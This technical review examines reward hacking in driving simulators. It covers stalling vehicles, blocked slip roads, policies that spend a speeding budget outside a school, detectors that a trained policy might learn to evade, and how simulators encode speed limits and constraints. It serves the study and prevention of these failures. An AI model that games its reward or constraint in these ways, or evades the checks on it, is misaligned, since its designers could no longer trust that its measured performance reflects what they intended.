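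The speed score is misleadingly named, because it takes points off for moving and turning. Turning it up is meant to produce slower drivers that are still realistic, but a vehicle that doesn't move gets the highest possible score. In an early version of the model, turning it up raised the score by 51.3 points, about six times as much as in the final version. Lu and colleagues also measured how the vehicles moved, and found that 76 per cent had stalled and that the average speed was only 61 per cent of the speed in the recordings. Judged by the score alone, the early version would have seemed to offer excellent control. In the final version, the vehicles kept 95 per cent of the recorded speed.

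The 76 per cent figure overstates the problem, because 65 per cent of vehicles also counted as stalled in the final version, only about two points more than when nobody steered them. A vehicle counts as stalled if it moves less than 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second, and many vehicles in recorded traffic are probably parked or queueing. The drop in average speed is better evidence that something had gone wrong.

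It is also unclear what fixed the problem, but longer training and two other improvements are likelier explanations than the gentler rule for labelling the recordings. Lu and colleagues present the problem as one of two failures that the gentler rule addresses. However, the early version also had only 40,000 training steps and lacked the two other improvements. A version with the old labelling rule and 200,000 training steps did about as well as the final one, with 65 per cent stalled and 94 per cent of the recorded speed.

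### Do abler policies game more?

Pan and colleagues concluded that more capable agents often earn more proxy reward and less true reward. They measured capability mainly by network size, but they also tested other measures. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy return about the same and lowered the true return. In the Atari game, longer training on one of the proxies improved both returns at first, then lowered the true return.

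Four of the nine proxies were exceptions and didn't lead to a low true return as networks grew. One of these, in the Atari game, rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

In most of the later driving cases, by contrast, the unintended behavior was worse in policies that were smaller or had less training. Waiting at green lights was most obvious early in training, and stalling was worst in the least-trained version of the traffic generator. Gigaflow has about ten times as many parameters as the Tartu policies and hardly ever ran a red light, even though Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward for traffic lights was very similar. The comparison is loose, since Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps and the Tartu policies had not.

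These findings are easier to reconcile if we compare the reward for the bad behaviour with the reward for the best good driving. In the motorway example, blocking the slip road earns more than even a perfect merge, so a better optimiser is more likely to end up doing it. Waiting at a green light earns less than skilled driving. If lights are red for four-fifths of the time, a car that never moves gets full speed points for four-fifths of the time, while a skilled driver can get them nearly all the time. Waiting earns more only for a policy that drives badly, so further training tends to remove it, apart from the residual slowing at green lights.

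The stop-line detour doesn't fit as well. It seems to earn more reward for any policy that can dodge oncoming traffic, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why Gigaflow avoided it.

If the best speeding drive earns more under the reward function than the best lawful drive, a small or briefly trained policy that obeys the speed limit is weak evidence that a larger one will. If the lawful drive earns more, a policy that speeds early in training may stop doing so without any change to the reward.

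### Catching the behaviour without the true reward

Outside an experiment, nobody has the true reward to plot, so Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable. The program follows the unknown policy through a simulated drive. Every few steps, it compares how likely each policy is to choose each action in that situation and adds up the differences into a suspicion score.

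Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A detector that averaged the differences over the drive scored 89 per cent on a task where a motorway narrows from four lanes to one, but only 53 per cent on the blocked slip road. A detector that used the range between the largest and smallest difference scored 71 per cent on the slip road, but 57 per cent when the fault was measuring speed only near the merge. Every detector tested scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

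These tests are small. The slip-road task had 23 policies, and one of the researchers used the true reward to label seven of them as bad. The method also detects difference from the trusted policy rather than harm, so a policy that drove much better would look suspicious too. If designers used the detector during training to discourage bad behaviour, the policy might learn to evade it.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

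*Correlated Proxies* uses a trusted policy to prevent the problem instead. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so its method penalises a policy for spending time in situations that are rare under a human-like reference policy. A result in the paper gives a guarantee. Write r for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward when the reference policy is driving. Then

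true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy and the reference spend their time. It is zero if they behave identically and rises steeply as the new policy spends time in situations the reference rarely encounters.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have got worse. The method trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ². A second network estimates χ² by learning to distinguish the two policies' driving.

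The results on the slip-road task were good. The table shows the median true return, in thousands, from five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training on the traffic task | True return |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | −57.38 |
| Human-like reference policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
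| True reward | −0.93 |

The penalty for unusual situations and actions closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising only unusual actions did nearly as well in the driving task, but it did not improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and blood-sugar tasks. Small changes in action can add up. If a car accelerates 0.1 metres per second squared more than the reference, each action looks almost normal, but after a minute the car is going 22 km/h faster.

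The table reports the best penalty strength for each method, but picking the best one requires the true reward. The theory's formula for the strength also depends on the true reward, through r. Even the sign of r can depend on which policy is driving. *Correlated Proxies* found a positive correlation between average speed and the true reward under its human-like policy, while Pan and colleagues found a negative one on the slip-road task under their own policies.

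The other drawback, which matters more for speed limits, is that a policy that stays close to human driving may also speed as humans do. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives in nuPlan, the humans scored about 96 out of 100 for keeping to the speed limit, lower than almost all the automated planners.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach, training the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy. The result is again a trade-off between proxy reward and distance from the reference policy, but the weight on distance is √(1 − r²)/r. The weight is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 3.2 at 0.3, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy when the designer assumes a lower correlation.

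Across five test environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's, and their performance varied less when the correlation changed. The designer must still supply a value for r and a reference policy. In situations that the reference policy never meets, the worst possible reward has no lower limit, so the theory offers no protection there.

### Correcting the reward from comparisons

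A third option is to repair the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a correction to the designer's proxy reward. A neural network learns this correction from comparisons between pairs of drives, one from a policy trained on the current reward and one from a reference policy. On the slip-road task, a person would see one drive with a blocked slip road and another with normal merging, and choose the second. The network then lowers the reward for what happened in the rejected drive, the policy trains again on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

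The training keeps the correction small in two ways. It discourages any change where the original proxy already ranks a pair of drives correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse drive over raising that of the better one, on the theory that most hackable rewards score some bad behaviour too highly. Both pressures weaken over successive rounds, in case that theory is wrong for a particular reward.

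On Pan and colleagues' reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. The reference policy doesn't have to be especially good, which is an advantage over methods that keep the trained policy close to the reference policy.

However, the comparisons in these experiments came from a standard mathematical model of human choice, not from people. A blocked slip road is easy to spot, but someone watching two drives on a 50 km/h road may not notice that one car is doing 56 km/h. If neither drive in a pair breaks the limit, or the reviewer can't see that one does, the comparison provides no information about speeding for training the reward.

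## How is a speed limit built into a simulated driving environment?

A simulator can check a car's speed exactly, and its designers decide what happens when the car exceeds the limit. They can stop the car from going any faster, reduce its reward, record a separate cost, end the drive, or just count the violation. Their choice affects what we can infer about a policy when the car stays within the limit.

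In the formulas below, v is the car's speed, L is the limit, and 1[v > L] equals 1 when the car is above the limit and 0 otherwise.

### Capping the speed

The most direct method changes the physics. After working out the car's new speed, the simulator lowers it to the limit if necessary:

v ← min(v, L).

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a cap of this kind in Gigaflow, the system that Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce. The cap is 20 metres per second multiplied by a random factor between two-thirds and 1.5, which gives 48 to 108 km/h. The simulator draws a new factor for each vehicle in each drive and shows the policy the resulting "maximum allowed speed". Despite its name, this cap belongs to the vehicle, like the limiter on a lorry, so it stays the same when the car turns off a main road into a side street.

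Rowe and colleagues adopt Gigaflow's dynamics in Gigapixel, their simulator for training camera-based policies, and describe the speed as "clipped to the speed limit". They don't specify which limit they mean. It could be Gigaflow's random cap or the fixed cap of 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in PufferDrive, the open-source simulator that Gigapixel extends. It could also be the limit in Gigapixel's own speeding penalty, which is the human driver's top speed in the recording of that drive plus 1 to 5 metres per second.

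If the simulator clipped speeds to the speed limit used in the penalty, no car could exceed that limit and the penalty would never apply. Rowe and colleagues may have left the penalty in the reward as a redundant term, but the clip more likely uses one of the two vehicle caps.

None of the three is the posted limit. If the recorded driver reached 60 km/h on a 50 km/h road, the penalty starts between 64 and 78 km/h. If the driver was stuck in a queue on the same road and never passed 18 km/h, it starts between 22 and 36 km/h. The clip is also part of the dynamics used for policies that choose accelerations directly. Gigapixel's camera-based policies instead plan a path for the self-driving car, which a separate controller follows, and Rowe and colleagues mention no cap in that controller.

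If the simulator caps a car's speed at the limit, the car can't speed, so a tester has to look at the actions the policy chooses at the cap. A policy that keeps applying the throttle there would presumably speed if the cap were higher.

It is also worth checking that the cap works. CommonRoad is a set of tools for testing motion planners. In the forum thread *No velocity restriction for ego vehicle?*, a CommonRoad user named Annabel described a simulated car that reached more than 70 metres per second on an open road, although its stated maximum was 50.8. A reply had explained that the car's acceleration should drop to zero above the maximum.

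### Penalties in the reward

An additive penalty takes off a fixed number of points while the car is above the limit. If the car earns ρ points per metre and loses w points per second of speeding, then

reward per second = ρv − w × 1[v > L].

On a drive that lasts a fixed time, speeding increases the total reward if ρ(v − L) is greater than w, where ρ is the reward per metre, v is the car's speed, L is the speed limit and w is the penalty per second for speeding. If the reward is one point per metre and the limit is 50 km/h, the penalty has to exceed 5.6 points per second for driving at 70 km/h to score less than driving at the limit. For 100 km/h, it has to exceed 13.9 points per second.

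Gigapixel subtracts a penalty from the reward for each 0.3-second step a vehicle spends above the speed limit. A weight sets the size of this penalty, up to 1 point per step. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, so at a weight of 0.5, two steps of speeding (0.6 seconds) cancel the reward for arriving. Rowe and colleagues draw the weight at random for each vehicle during training and give it to the policy as an input. After training, they fix all the weights at values meant to produce a careful driver, but they set the speeding weight to zero. If the resulting policy keeps its speed down, the cause is probably something else, such as the penalties for collisions and harsh acceleration.

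A multiplicative penalty scales the reward for progress instead:

reward per second = ρv × p(v),

where p(v) is 1 up to the limit and smaller above it. Speeding now pays only if p(v) × v is greater than L. The reward per metre has dropped out of the condition, so doubling it can't make speeding pay, as it can with an additive penalty.

If the factor falls to zero, as it does in CaRL at 8 km/h above the limit, a car can't gain reward by speeding, however fast it goes. A car that covers d metres at speed v, where the limit is L, loses the points for those d metres and saves a time of d/L − d/v. Driving at the limit for that long would cover d(1 − L/v) metres, which is always less than d. For instance, a car that does 70 km/h for 100 metres of a 50 km/h road loses the points for those 100 metres and saves only enough time to drive another 29 at the limit. The factor affects only the reward it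 multiplies, so a separate bonus for arriving early would still reward speeding.

A designer can also accidentally make an additive penalty behave somewhat like a multiplicative one. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page for the open-source driving simulator MetaDrive, includes the reward code for drives based on recorded traffic. By default, the code adds points for progress, subtracts points for poor steering and position, and then sets any negative total to zero. If someone adds a speeding penalty to that sum, a speeding step can lose no more than it would otherwise have earned, however large the penalty is.

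Under either kind of penalty, a policy that obeys the limit shows that doing so earned more reward than speeding on the training roads. The multiplicative penalty keeps speeding less rewarding across a wider range of rewards, which is useful if the aim is a car that obeys the limit. It doesn't help a tester who wants to know how the policy would drive if speeding earned more reward, because the policy may never have been in that situation.

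### Ending the drive

Designers can also end the drive when the car breaks a rule, so it loses the reward it could still have earned. Many simulators do this for crashes. Sisask and colleagues end a car's drive after a collision if its collision weight is at least 0.5, reasoning that a real drive would end there too. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) also end drives in the CARLA simulator when the car stays off the road, stays in the wrong lane or drives too slowly for too long. The rule against slow driving is in effect a minimum speed limit, and it removes the option of staying parked.

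The same rule for speeding would impose a penalty that shrinks during the drive. If the car earns one point per metre on a one-kilometre route, it loses 900 points by speeding 100 metres after the start but only 10 by speeding 10 metres before the end. A policy trained this way might obey the limit for most of the route and break it near the destination.

The rule fails completely if the remaining reward is negative. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step until it arrives and still has 300 steps to go. Speeding ends the drive and avoids nearly all of that loss, so training would favour speeding as soon as possible. highway-env's *Rewards* explains that this lightweight driving simulator forbids negative rewards for a similar reason, since a policy might otherwise crash on purpose to end a drive that is going badly. The simulator rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, on the grounds that adding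 a constant doesn't change which policy is best. That is only true if the policy can't affect how long the drive lasts, because adding a constant to every step otherwise changes the value of staying on the road.

Rowe and colleagues use a milder version, in which a car that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for the others. Speeding does not cause a car to be stopped.

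### A separate cost

The tasks in Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* are a simple example of a cost kept separate from the reward. Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated tasks for studying reinforcement learning with constraints, and these tasks involve robots rather than cars, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot has to move as fast as possible while respecting a speed threshold. At every step,

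cost = 1[v > threshold].

The cost slows the robot down only if the training method uses it, usually by capping the total. If the cap is 25 violations in a run of 1,000 steps, the robot can exceed the threshold for 2.5 per cent of the run and still satisfy the constraint. The cost is also the same whether the robot is slightly above the threshold or moving at twice that speed.

Keeping the two totals separate lets a tester see whether the car drove more slowly or incurred more penalties, either of which could lower a single combined reward.

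Safety-Gymnasium's tasks reward speed, which creates a strong incentive to break the limit. But each robot has one fixed threshold, so a robot that obeys may have learned a gait that stays below that speed rather than a rule about thresholds. For versions in which several policies each control part of a robot, the developers set thresholds by experiment for only eight arrangements, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Tasks*.

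Driving simulators with a cost signal tend to use it for crashes. By default, MetaDrive assigns a cost of 1 for hitting a vehicle or object, or for leaving the road, and no cost for speeding. Its documentation also lists a cost for hitting a person, but the basic environment's cost function, printed below that list, doesn't check for that kind of collision. Testers should read the code as well as the list of settings.

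Anyone who adds speeding to this cost should give it a separate bound. A crash normally ends the drive in MetaDrive, so it adds only 1 to the total. Driving at 70 km/h for a kilometre adds about 514 if the simulator takes ten steps per second. With a single bound of 25 on the sum, a policy that rarely sped could crash on every drive and still satisfy the constraint.

### Limits that training ignores

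A simulator may measure speeding without using the result in training. The nuPlan score, for example, includes a component for keeping to the speed limit. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on nuPlan but trained it in Gigaflow, where the reward has no term for speeding.

Under this arrangement, a policy that obeys the limit can't be doing so to avoid a speeding penalty, but something else may be keeping it slow. Gigaflow's reward penalises harsh acceleration and increases the collision penalty at high speed, both of which discourage fast driving on busy or winding roads. The cap on speed in Gigaflow's physics may also have contributed. The researchers planned the car's path in nuPlan by running Gigaflow's simulator 0.3 seconds ahead at each step, so the cap presumably applied during the test too.

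highway-env's developers give a reason to expect some good driving without specific rewards. They don't reward keeping a safe distance, because the car in front may brake at any moment and a policy that avoids crashes should learn to leave a gap. This argument works for rules that prevent crashes in the simulator, but not for a speed limit on a straight, empty road.

### Five simulators compared

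The table describes the standard versions of five simulators. Researchers can override nearly all of these defaults, and many do.

| Simulator | Posted limits? | Does the policy observe them? | Do they vary? | Effect of speeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env | A setting for each lane | Not by default | One value on the standard motorway | None on reward |
| MetaDrive | A field for each lane | Not by default | If the designer sets them | None on reward or cost |
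| CARLA | Yes, in the map and on signs | If a camera sees the sign or the designer supplies the number | Yes, by road | None on the usual benchmark score |
| nuPlan | Yes, in the map | If the planner reads them from the map | Yes, by lane | Lowers the score |
| Waymax | In the underlying dataset | Not by default | Yes, in the dataset | None on the standard measures |

In CARLA, the researcher defines the reward. Its benchmarks count faults such as collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the road, but the results that Sisask and colleagues report include no column for speeding. A policy could therefore ignore every speed limit on the map without directly losing points. Only nuPlan penalises speeding by default, and it does so in the score rather than in a training reward.

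### When obedience is informative

A tester can find out whether a policy has learned the speed limit only if the policy can observe the limit, the limit varies independently of road type, and the policy would otherwise drive faster than the limit.

A policy with no information about the posted limit can't respond when the limit changes. Rowe and colleagues penalise the policy for exceeding the recorded driver's top speed plus a margin. The policy receives the margin as an input, but the inputs they list don't include the top speed, so it has to estimate the limit from the road and the traffic. Khanzada and Kwon's policy drives from camera images without a map or a route, so it could get information about a posted limit only from signs or the look of the road.

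Sometimes the speed limit reaches the policy indirectly. Sisask and colleagues don't list the limit among the policy's inputs, but they place waypoints an average of five seconds apart for a car driving at the limit. The average gap is therefore about 69 metres on a 50 km/h road and 42 metres on a 30 km/h road. The policy sees the positions of the next two waypoints, so it could in principle learn to slow down when they are close together. If a tester then changed the posted limit but left the waypoints in place, the policy would have no way to detect the change, and its failure to respond would prove little about whether it had learned the limit.

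The limit also has to vary independently of the road. Wide, straight roads usually have higher limits than narrow, winding ones, so a policy that judges its speed by the width of the road can obey most limits without using the posted number. Testing the policy in a new town does not solve this, since the same pattern usually holds there. A new town also tests general driving skill. Khanzada and Kwon trained policies in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, with no other traffic and the same weather. Their best method completed 86 per cent of drives in one new town and 37 per cent in the other. Differences that large would make it hard to attribute a change in speeding to the limit.

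It is better to keep the road the same and change only the speed limit. Gigaflow's random cap shows how to do this in training. The simulator draws the cap independently of the road and gives it to the policy as an input. If designers used such a number as a limit the car could break, the policy would have to use the number to obey the limit.

Finally, the limit has to be binding, meaning that the car could earn more reward by breaking it than by obeying it. If the reward includes a speeding penalty, this comparison should leave the penalty out, because a large enough penalty would make any limit seem non-binding.

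Whether a speed limit is binding depends on how the reward adds up over a drive. The table compares two cars on a clear road with a 50 km/h limit. The first three rows use MetaDrive's reward of one point per metre on a one-kilometre route, leaving out its 10-point bonus for arriving. The last row uses highway-env's speed term, scaled to give 0 points per step to a stationary car and 1 at 100 km/h.

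| Reward | At 50 km/h | At 70 km/h | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, whole route | 1,000 | 1,000 | no |
| Distance, drive stops after 60 seconds | 833 | 1,000 | yes |
| Distance, whole route, discounted | 139 | 193 | yes |
| Speed, 100 steps | 50 | 70 | yes |

The discounted row uses ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99. A tester who compared only the undiscounted totals would wrongly conclude that the policy had nothing to gain by speeding during training.

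Other parts of the reward can keep a car below the speed limit, so that the limit has no effect. In the Tartu simulator, a car loses points whenever its sideways acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 30 metres, that happens above √(3 × 30), or about 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h). At the weight that Sisask and colleagues use in their tests, a car going faster than this loses 0.1 points per second, twice what a car driving at the speed limit earns from waypoints. The penalty therefore favours taking the bend slowly whether the posted limit is 50 or 90 km/h.

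Designers sometimes deliberately remove the incentive to break a rule. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights in training to 10 seconds or less, because a policy that discounts later rewards might earn more by running a long red light, despite the penalty. They argue that when lights are short and the penalty is large, running a red light never pays off. They found that the trained policy also waited at the much longer lights that sometimes appear in benchmarks. This is encouraging evidence of generalisation, since waiting at those lights delayed later rewards for longer than it had in training. A comparable test for speeding would use an empty road longer than any in the training maps, where driving fast could save more time.

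The violation rate should also cover only the time when the limit is binding, that is, when the car could gain by speeding. Suppose a car spends 80 per cent of a drive in queues and on tight bends and the rest on clear road, where it speeds half the time. Its violation rate is 10 per cent over the whole drive but 50 per cent over the time when the limit is binding.

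## When does a constraint do more than a penalty in the reward?

When the reward includes a penalty for speeding, the designer chooses its weight, and training determines how much the policy speeds. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable amount of speeding directly, and the training method searches for a penalty weight that keeps the policy within that amount. This spares the designer from tuning the weight by hand. Whether the policy also drives better depends on how the designer counts violations and adds them up.

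### A budget and a price

The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Write J_R(π) for the average return of policy π and J_C(π) for its average cost. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. If the cost is 1 for every step above the speed limit and J_C averages over steps, then J_C is the share of driving time spent speeding, and d = 0.1 allows 10 per cent.

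Most methods work with the Lagrangian of this problem,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is never negative. While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so maximising L is the same as training on an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ for each step of speeding. A Lagrangian method is therefore a penalty method in which the penalty changes during training.

### One update of PPO-Lagrangian

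*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for a typical update. Suppose speeding earns 6 points per second more than lawful driving, the policy currently speeds 40 per cent of the time, the budget is 10 per cent and λ is 5.

Ordinary PPO compares what happened with a forecast of the return. PPO-Lagrangian adds a second forecast, for cost, so each action gets two scores, called advantages, for how much more reward and how much more cost it led to than the policy's average. A second of speeding has a reward advantage of 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 and a cost advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The method combines them:

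A = A_R − λA_C = 3.6 − 5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The result is positive, so PPO makes speeding slightly more likely, with a cap on how far one update can move the probability. The method then adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

With a step size α of 2, λ rises to 5 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 5.6. If the policy still speeds about 40 per cent of the time in the next round, λ rises to 6.2. The combined advantage is then 3.6 − 6.2 × 0.6, or −0.12, and PPO starts to make speeding less likely.

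The multiplier responds only to speeding that has already happened. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) criticises Lagrangian methods for this and adds a penalty that takes effect before the policy reaches the bound. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) keeps the multiplier but adjusts it differently, which shortened this lag in simulated car tasks.

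*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that doesn't need a penalty weight tuned by trial and error. At each update, the method looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the allowed limit. In the motorway example below, it could let the share of speeding rise to 10 per cent and hold it there. The paper says the method guarantees that the policy satisfies the constraint throughout training. In practice, as *TRC* (2023) explains, each update uses straight-line approximations of reward and cost, so a policy can still exceed the cost limit. According to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), PPO-Lagrangian is relatively simple and keeps to constraints better than this method does.

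### Ten per cent of a motorway

Suppose a car earns one point per metre on a motorway with a limit of 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and can reach 36 metres per second (130 km/h). The table shows how many points it earns per second when each second of speeding carries one of three penalties.

| Share of time speeding | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
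| 0% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 30.6 | 30.1 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 100% | 36 | 31 | 30 | 29 |

Constant speeding is the best policy if the penalty is below 6, and constant obedience is the best if it is above 6. If a constraint instead allows speeding up to 10 per cent of the time, the best policy is a mixture that speeds exactly 10 per cent of the time and earns 30.6 points per second before any penalty. No fixed penalty makes that mixture the single best policy, because all policies score the same at a penalty of exactly 6, and one of the extremes scores higher at any other value.

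Here the constraint can set a budget of one minute of speeding in every ten, which a penalty can't do, but few designers would want a car that speeds that much. They might still allow a small budget for brief overshoots where the speed limit changes. If the budget is zero, a penalty of 7 gives the same result as the constraint.

### The school street

Suppose the car spends 10 per cent of its driving time on a street beside a school, where the limit is 8 metres per second (29 km/h) and the car could drive at 17 (61 km/h). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the car's speed does not affect how long it spends on each road.

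Speeding gains 9 points per second on the school street and 6 on the motorway. A penalty of 7 therefore stops the car from speeding on the motorway but not at the school. A constraint of 10 per cent does no better:

| Policy | Share of time speeding | Points per second |
|---|---|---|
| Never speeds | 0% | 27.8 |
| Speeds for a ninth of its motorway time | 10% | 28.4 |
| Speeds for all of its time at the school | 10% | 28.7 |

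The best policy uses the whole budget at the school, so the car meets the constraint but breaks the school limit on every visit. PPO-Lagrangian could easily converge to this policy, because it is the best one for any multiplier between 6 and 9.

A policy can game a constraint too. The constraint limits total seconds of speeding as a stand-in for danger, and it counts a second at 61 km/h outside a school the same as a second at 130 km/h on a motorway. Optimisation leads the policy to use its allowed seconds where each one adds the most reward, which may be where speeding does the most harm.

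A designer can give each kind of road its own budget, or make some violations use more of the budget. If a second of speeding past the school uses 10 units, it gains only 0.9 points per unit, compared with 6 on the motorway, so the car speeds on the motorway instead. If the budget counts metres per second above the limit, the amount used in this example equals the points gained on both roads, and the car has no reason to prefer either. Counting the square of the excess spreads the speeding out. With an average budget of 4, the best policy drives 2 metres per second above the limit everywhere, at 10 past the school and 32 on the motorway.

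### Averages, drives and steps

How the cost is added up matters as much as what it counts. C is the share of one drive that the car spends speeding.

| Bound | Requirement | Can the car speed at the school? |
|---|---|---|
| On average | The mean of C over all drives is at most 10% | Yes |
| On each drive | C is at most 10% on every drive | Yes, if the speeding takes up no more than 10% of the drive |
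| On each step | The car is never above the limit | No |

A CMDP usually bounds the average amount of speeding across drives. A car can satisfy that bound by speeding throughout one drive in ten and obeying the limit on the other nine. A bound on each drive rules this out, but still lets the car speed past a school on every trip if it obeys the limit on the motorway that makes up the rest of the trip.

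Many definitions of the average, including the one in Zhang and colleagues' theory, also give later violations less weight. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the first 23 seconds of a long drive carry 90 per cent of the total weight. A car that obeys for 23 seconds and then speeds for an hour satisfies a constraint that limits this average to 10 per cent. Discounting shrinks the gain from late speeding at the same rate, so training doesn't favour this pattern, but the constraint doesn't exclude it. A tester should count the actual seconds spent speeding, without discounting them.

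*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two methods for bounding the cost at each step. The first replaces the single multiplier with a function λ(s) of the situation s. In the example, the multiplier could then rise above 9 at the school while staying just above 6 on the motorway. The second is a safety layer, which changes the policy's chosen action as little as possible to keep the predicted cost within the bound. For a speed limit L, a speed v and a step of length Δt, a safety layer could cap the acceleration at (L − v)/Δt.

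That cap fails where the limit suddenly drops. A car that enters the school street at 30 metres per second would have to slow to 8 in a tenth of a second. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, it has to start slowing down (30² − 8²)/(2 × 3), or about 139 metres, before the sign. If it detects the new limit only 50 metres ahead, it needs emergency braking of more than 8 metres per second squared. A multiplier that depends on the situation can flag such cases. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses one in a version of PPO-Lagrangian for driving. A multiplier of zero means the car satisfies the constraint with some margin, and a positive finite one means it is right at the boundary. An infinite multiplier, in practice any value above a set threshold, means the car can no longer satisfy the constraint.

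A method can also combine a strict rule with a budget. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025) trains vehicles that create hazards for another car. It prevents these vehicles from choosing actions that break traffic rules, and uses a cost to discourage milder interference. As with a cap in the simulator's physics, a tester should look at the actions the policy prefers before a safety layer or a list of forbidden actions overrules them.

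### Can a single reward do the same job?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true. Constraints are an obvious test, because if the hypothesis covers them, there should be a reward that has the same effect as each constraint.

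*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, at the best λ, the highest achievable value of the Lagrangian equals the best return within the budget, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. At any other λ, the Lagrangian's highest value is at least as high as that return. This seems at first to settle the question in favour of rewards. In the motorway example, the best λ is 6, and every policy then gives the Lagrangian a value of 30 + 6 × 0.1 = 30.6, which is what the best mixture earns.

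The proof is based on how often a policy takes each action in each situation. For any two policies, and any proportion, there is a third policy whose frequencies are a blend of theirs in that proportion. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so they blend in the same proportion. The curve of the best return for each limit on cost is therefore concave, and for every point on it there is a penalty weight at which no other point has a higher penalized return.

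The theorem assumes that the environment behaves in one fixed way. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain dynamics in which the two values differ. This could matter to a designer who wants a constraint to hold on both wet and dry roads.

Even without that complication, knowing the right weight for each constraint isn't enough to find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between three places. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and as much as possible in the third, which it must leave after every visit. If the weights on the first two places are low, the agent spends half its time in the third and less than the required third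 in at least one of the others. If one of the weights is high, the agent stays in the place with that weight for ever. When both weights equal 1, the agent earns the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal, whether or not it meets the time requirements. The motorway example has the same problem at a penalty of 6.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the current λ as an input, training it for many values of λ, and continuing to adjust λ after training. On the motorway, each second of speeding would raise λ by nine times as much as a lawful second lowers it. The car would speed while λ was below 6 and obey the limit while it was above 6, so it would speed for one second in ten. They prove that the agent then meets its constraints in the long run, with a return close to the best possible, even though none of the policies it switches between would do so alone.

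In ordinary training with a moving multiplier, the policy also switches back and forth, but more slowly, because it has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run, λ crossed the critical value after about 382,000 short trials, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000. Average cost over a training run can therefore be within the budget while the policy saved at the end is well above it, so a tester has to measure the saved policy.

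Csaba Szepesvári reaches a similar conclusion in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). For any fixed reward, there is always a best policy that never randomises, but in some constrained problems every best policy randomises, and policies that don't can be far worse. No fixed reward can therefore reliably single out the right policy for those problems, and Szepesvári considers the reward hypothesis limiting whenever there are such constraints. He adds that a randomised policy is hard to justify in a self-driving car, because people will ask why the car did what it did.

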